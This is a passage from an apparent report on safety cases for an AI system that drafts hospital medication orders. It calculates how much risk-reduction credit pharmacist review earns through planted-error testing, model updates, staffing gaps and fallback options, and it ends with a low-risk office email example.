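A model update can weaken the barrier even if the pharmacists perform as before. Suppose a new version still sends them four harmful orders a year, but three are now omissions instead of one. At the cautious miss rates of 25 per cent for omissions and 10 per cent for the rest, 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.85 harmful orders a year could reach patients, which is above the hospital's target of 0.5.

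The hospital may not know about an update. Lee and colleagues point out that AI applications often depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. The hospital should therefore require, as a condition of purchase, advance notice of updates and the right to keep the old version during testing. It could also run the same fifty test cases every week and investigate unexpected changes in the output.

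Retesting would take about six weeks if the hospital planted one error in every 50 orders. At 20,000 orders a year, or about 55 a day, that rate gives roughly one test a day, and the pharmacists need 46 tests, of which they may miss only one. The hospital could run the new version on old cases, collect its mistakes, and plant them while the old version stays in use. However, one error in 50 is more than three times the usual planting rate, which could make the pharmacists more alert, so the restored credit should be provisional until tests at the usual rate confirm it.

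Short lapses don't always require the hospital to stop. With full credit, the calculation gives 0.4 harmful orders a year, slightly below the target. If a share *x* of harmful orders reaches pharmacists at times when the hospital can claim no credit, the total becomes:

harmful orders a year = 4x + 0.4 × (1 − x)

This stays within 0.5 only if *x* is below about 2.8 per cent, the equivalent of ten days a year. In the filled-in record, orders above the workload limit already bring *x* to 2 per cent, assuming harmful orders are as common in busy hours as in quiet ones. That leaves less than three days a year for agency cover or an overdue test. The hospital could lower that 2 per cent by making orders above the limit wait or sending them to another tested pharmacist.

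Staff turnover uses up this allowance much faster. If a new pharmacist with no credit takes over a quarter of the orders, the yearly figure rises to 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 for as long as the arrangement lasts. A tested colleague should therefore check the newcomer's orders until the newcomer has enough results. This would be expensive in a pharmacy with four people, but losing one experienced reviewer also matters most there.

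One person's bad result needs more careful interpretation than a failed test for the whole group. Suppose one pharmacist accounts for three of the five misses. If all four pharmacists had the same true miss rate of about 4 per cent, there would still be roughly a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them missed three or more of the 29 errors she was tested on. The hospital should ask what happened and test her further, but it has no good evidence yet that she is worse than her colleagues.

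### What to do without the credit

Bridges and colleagues list several options for a chemical plant whose operators would respond too slowly. The plant can redesign the response to be faster, redesign the process to be less risky, or add another protection layer, such as an automatic one. They also allow the plant to try another validation method. That is reasonable when the first method was a rough estimate, but a hospital whose pharmacists have failed a planted-error test shouldn't replace the result with an expert's opinion.

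The hospital can restrict which drugs the AI system handles. Without credit for the pharmacists, four harmful orders a year count as reaching patients, eight times the target, so the remaining drugs would have to account for at most one eighth of those orders. Limiting the system to drugs that are hard to overdose on might achieve this, but the hospital would need its own error data to know.

The hospital can also add an automatic barrier, which would have to stop seven in eight of the harmful orders that pass the dose check. Blocking orders that conflict with a recorded allergy would address only one kind of error. If allergies account for one in four harmful orders, even a perfect allergy block would leave three harmful orders a year, so the hospital would still have to restrict the system.

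If neither remedy is enough, the hospital has to stop using the system for these orders. Lee and colleagues describe safety claims that require a system to halt, reduce its functions or hand over to a person when it leaves its tested limits. Handing over is not a safe fallback if the person is the same pharmacist reading the same AI-written orders, because that review no longer counts as a barrier. Doctors would have to write the orders themselves, and the hospital should practise this switch before it needs it. The old process also produces errors, so the hospital should compare it with the AI system before assuming that stopping is safer.

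Pharmacists should keep reviewing any AI-proposed orders that remain, because even an uncredited review may prevent harm.

### Cost and proportion

Testing is probably the largest recurring task. If a pharmacist needs half an hour to prepare each planted error, preparing 116 takes 58 hours a year, and reviewing them takes about four more. If an ordinary review takes two minutes, the pharmacists spend about 670 hours a year on 20,000 orders, so testing adds a little under a tenth to their review time. The software that removes planted errors before they reach patients would cost extra, and a small hospital might need its supplier to provide it.

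A full outside review of every barrier is harder to justify, since the DeepMind review took about four person-months. But the reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and they later suggested that reviewers in closer contact with a developer could return an incomplete case early. An auditor could similarly spend an hour checking the third column for empty entries before starting a detailed examination.

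*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) includes both traceability and proportionality to risk among the established norms of safety assurance. The two can conflict, because tracing every statement to its evidence costs money even when little could go wrong. Mondaq's article sensibly exempts low-risk uses, saying that not every AI-assisted email needs a detailed record.

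Suppose an office worker asks an AI system to draft an email about a meeting room change, then reads the draft and sends it. If the draft gives the wrong room and she misses the mistake, a few colleagues walk to the wrong place. The company could accept this risk even if nobody read the drafts, so its analysis doesn't need to credit her reading as a barrier. One line in the company's list of AI uses is enough documentation: "No credit claimed for human review; errors are minor and easy to correct."

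A deployer can apply the same test to any use by removing the person from the safety analysis and checking whether the remaining risk is still acceptable. The result depends on the task as much as on the software. If a clinic uses the same email assistant to draft replies to patients about their medicines, a mistake that no one catches could injure a patient. Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of such errors, so a clinic that relies on its doctors to catch them needs the full record.
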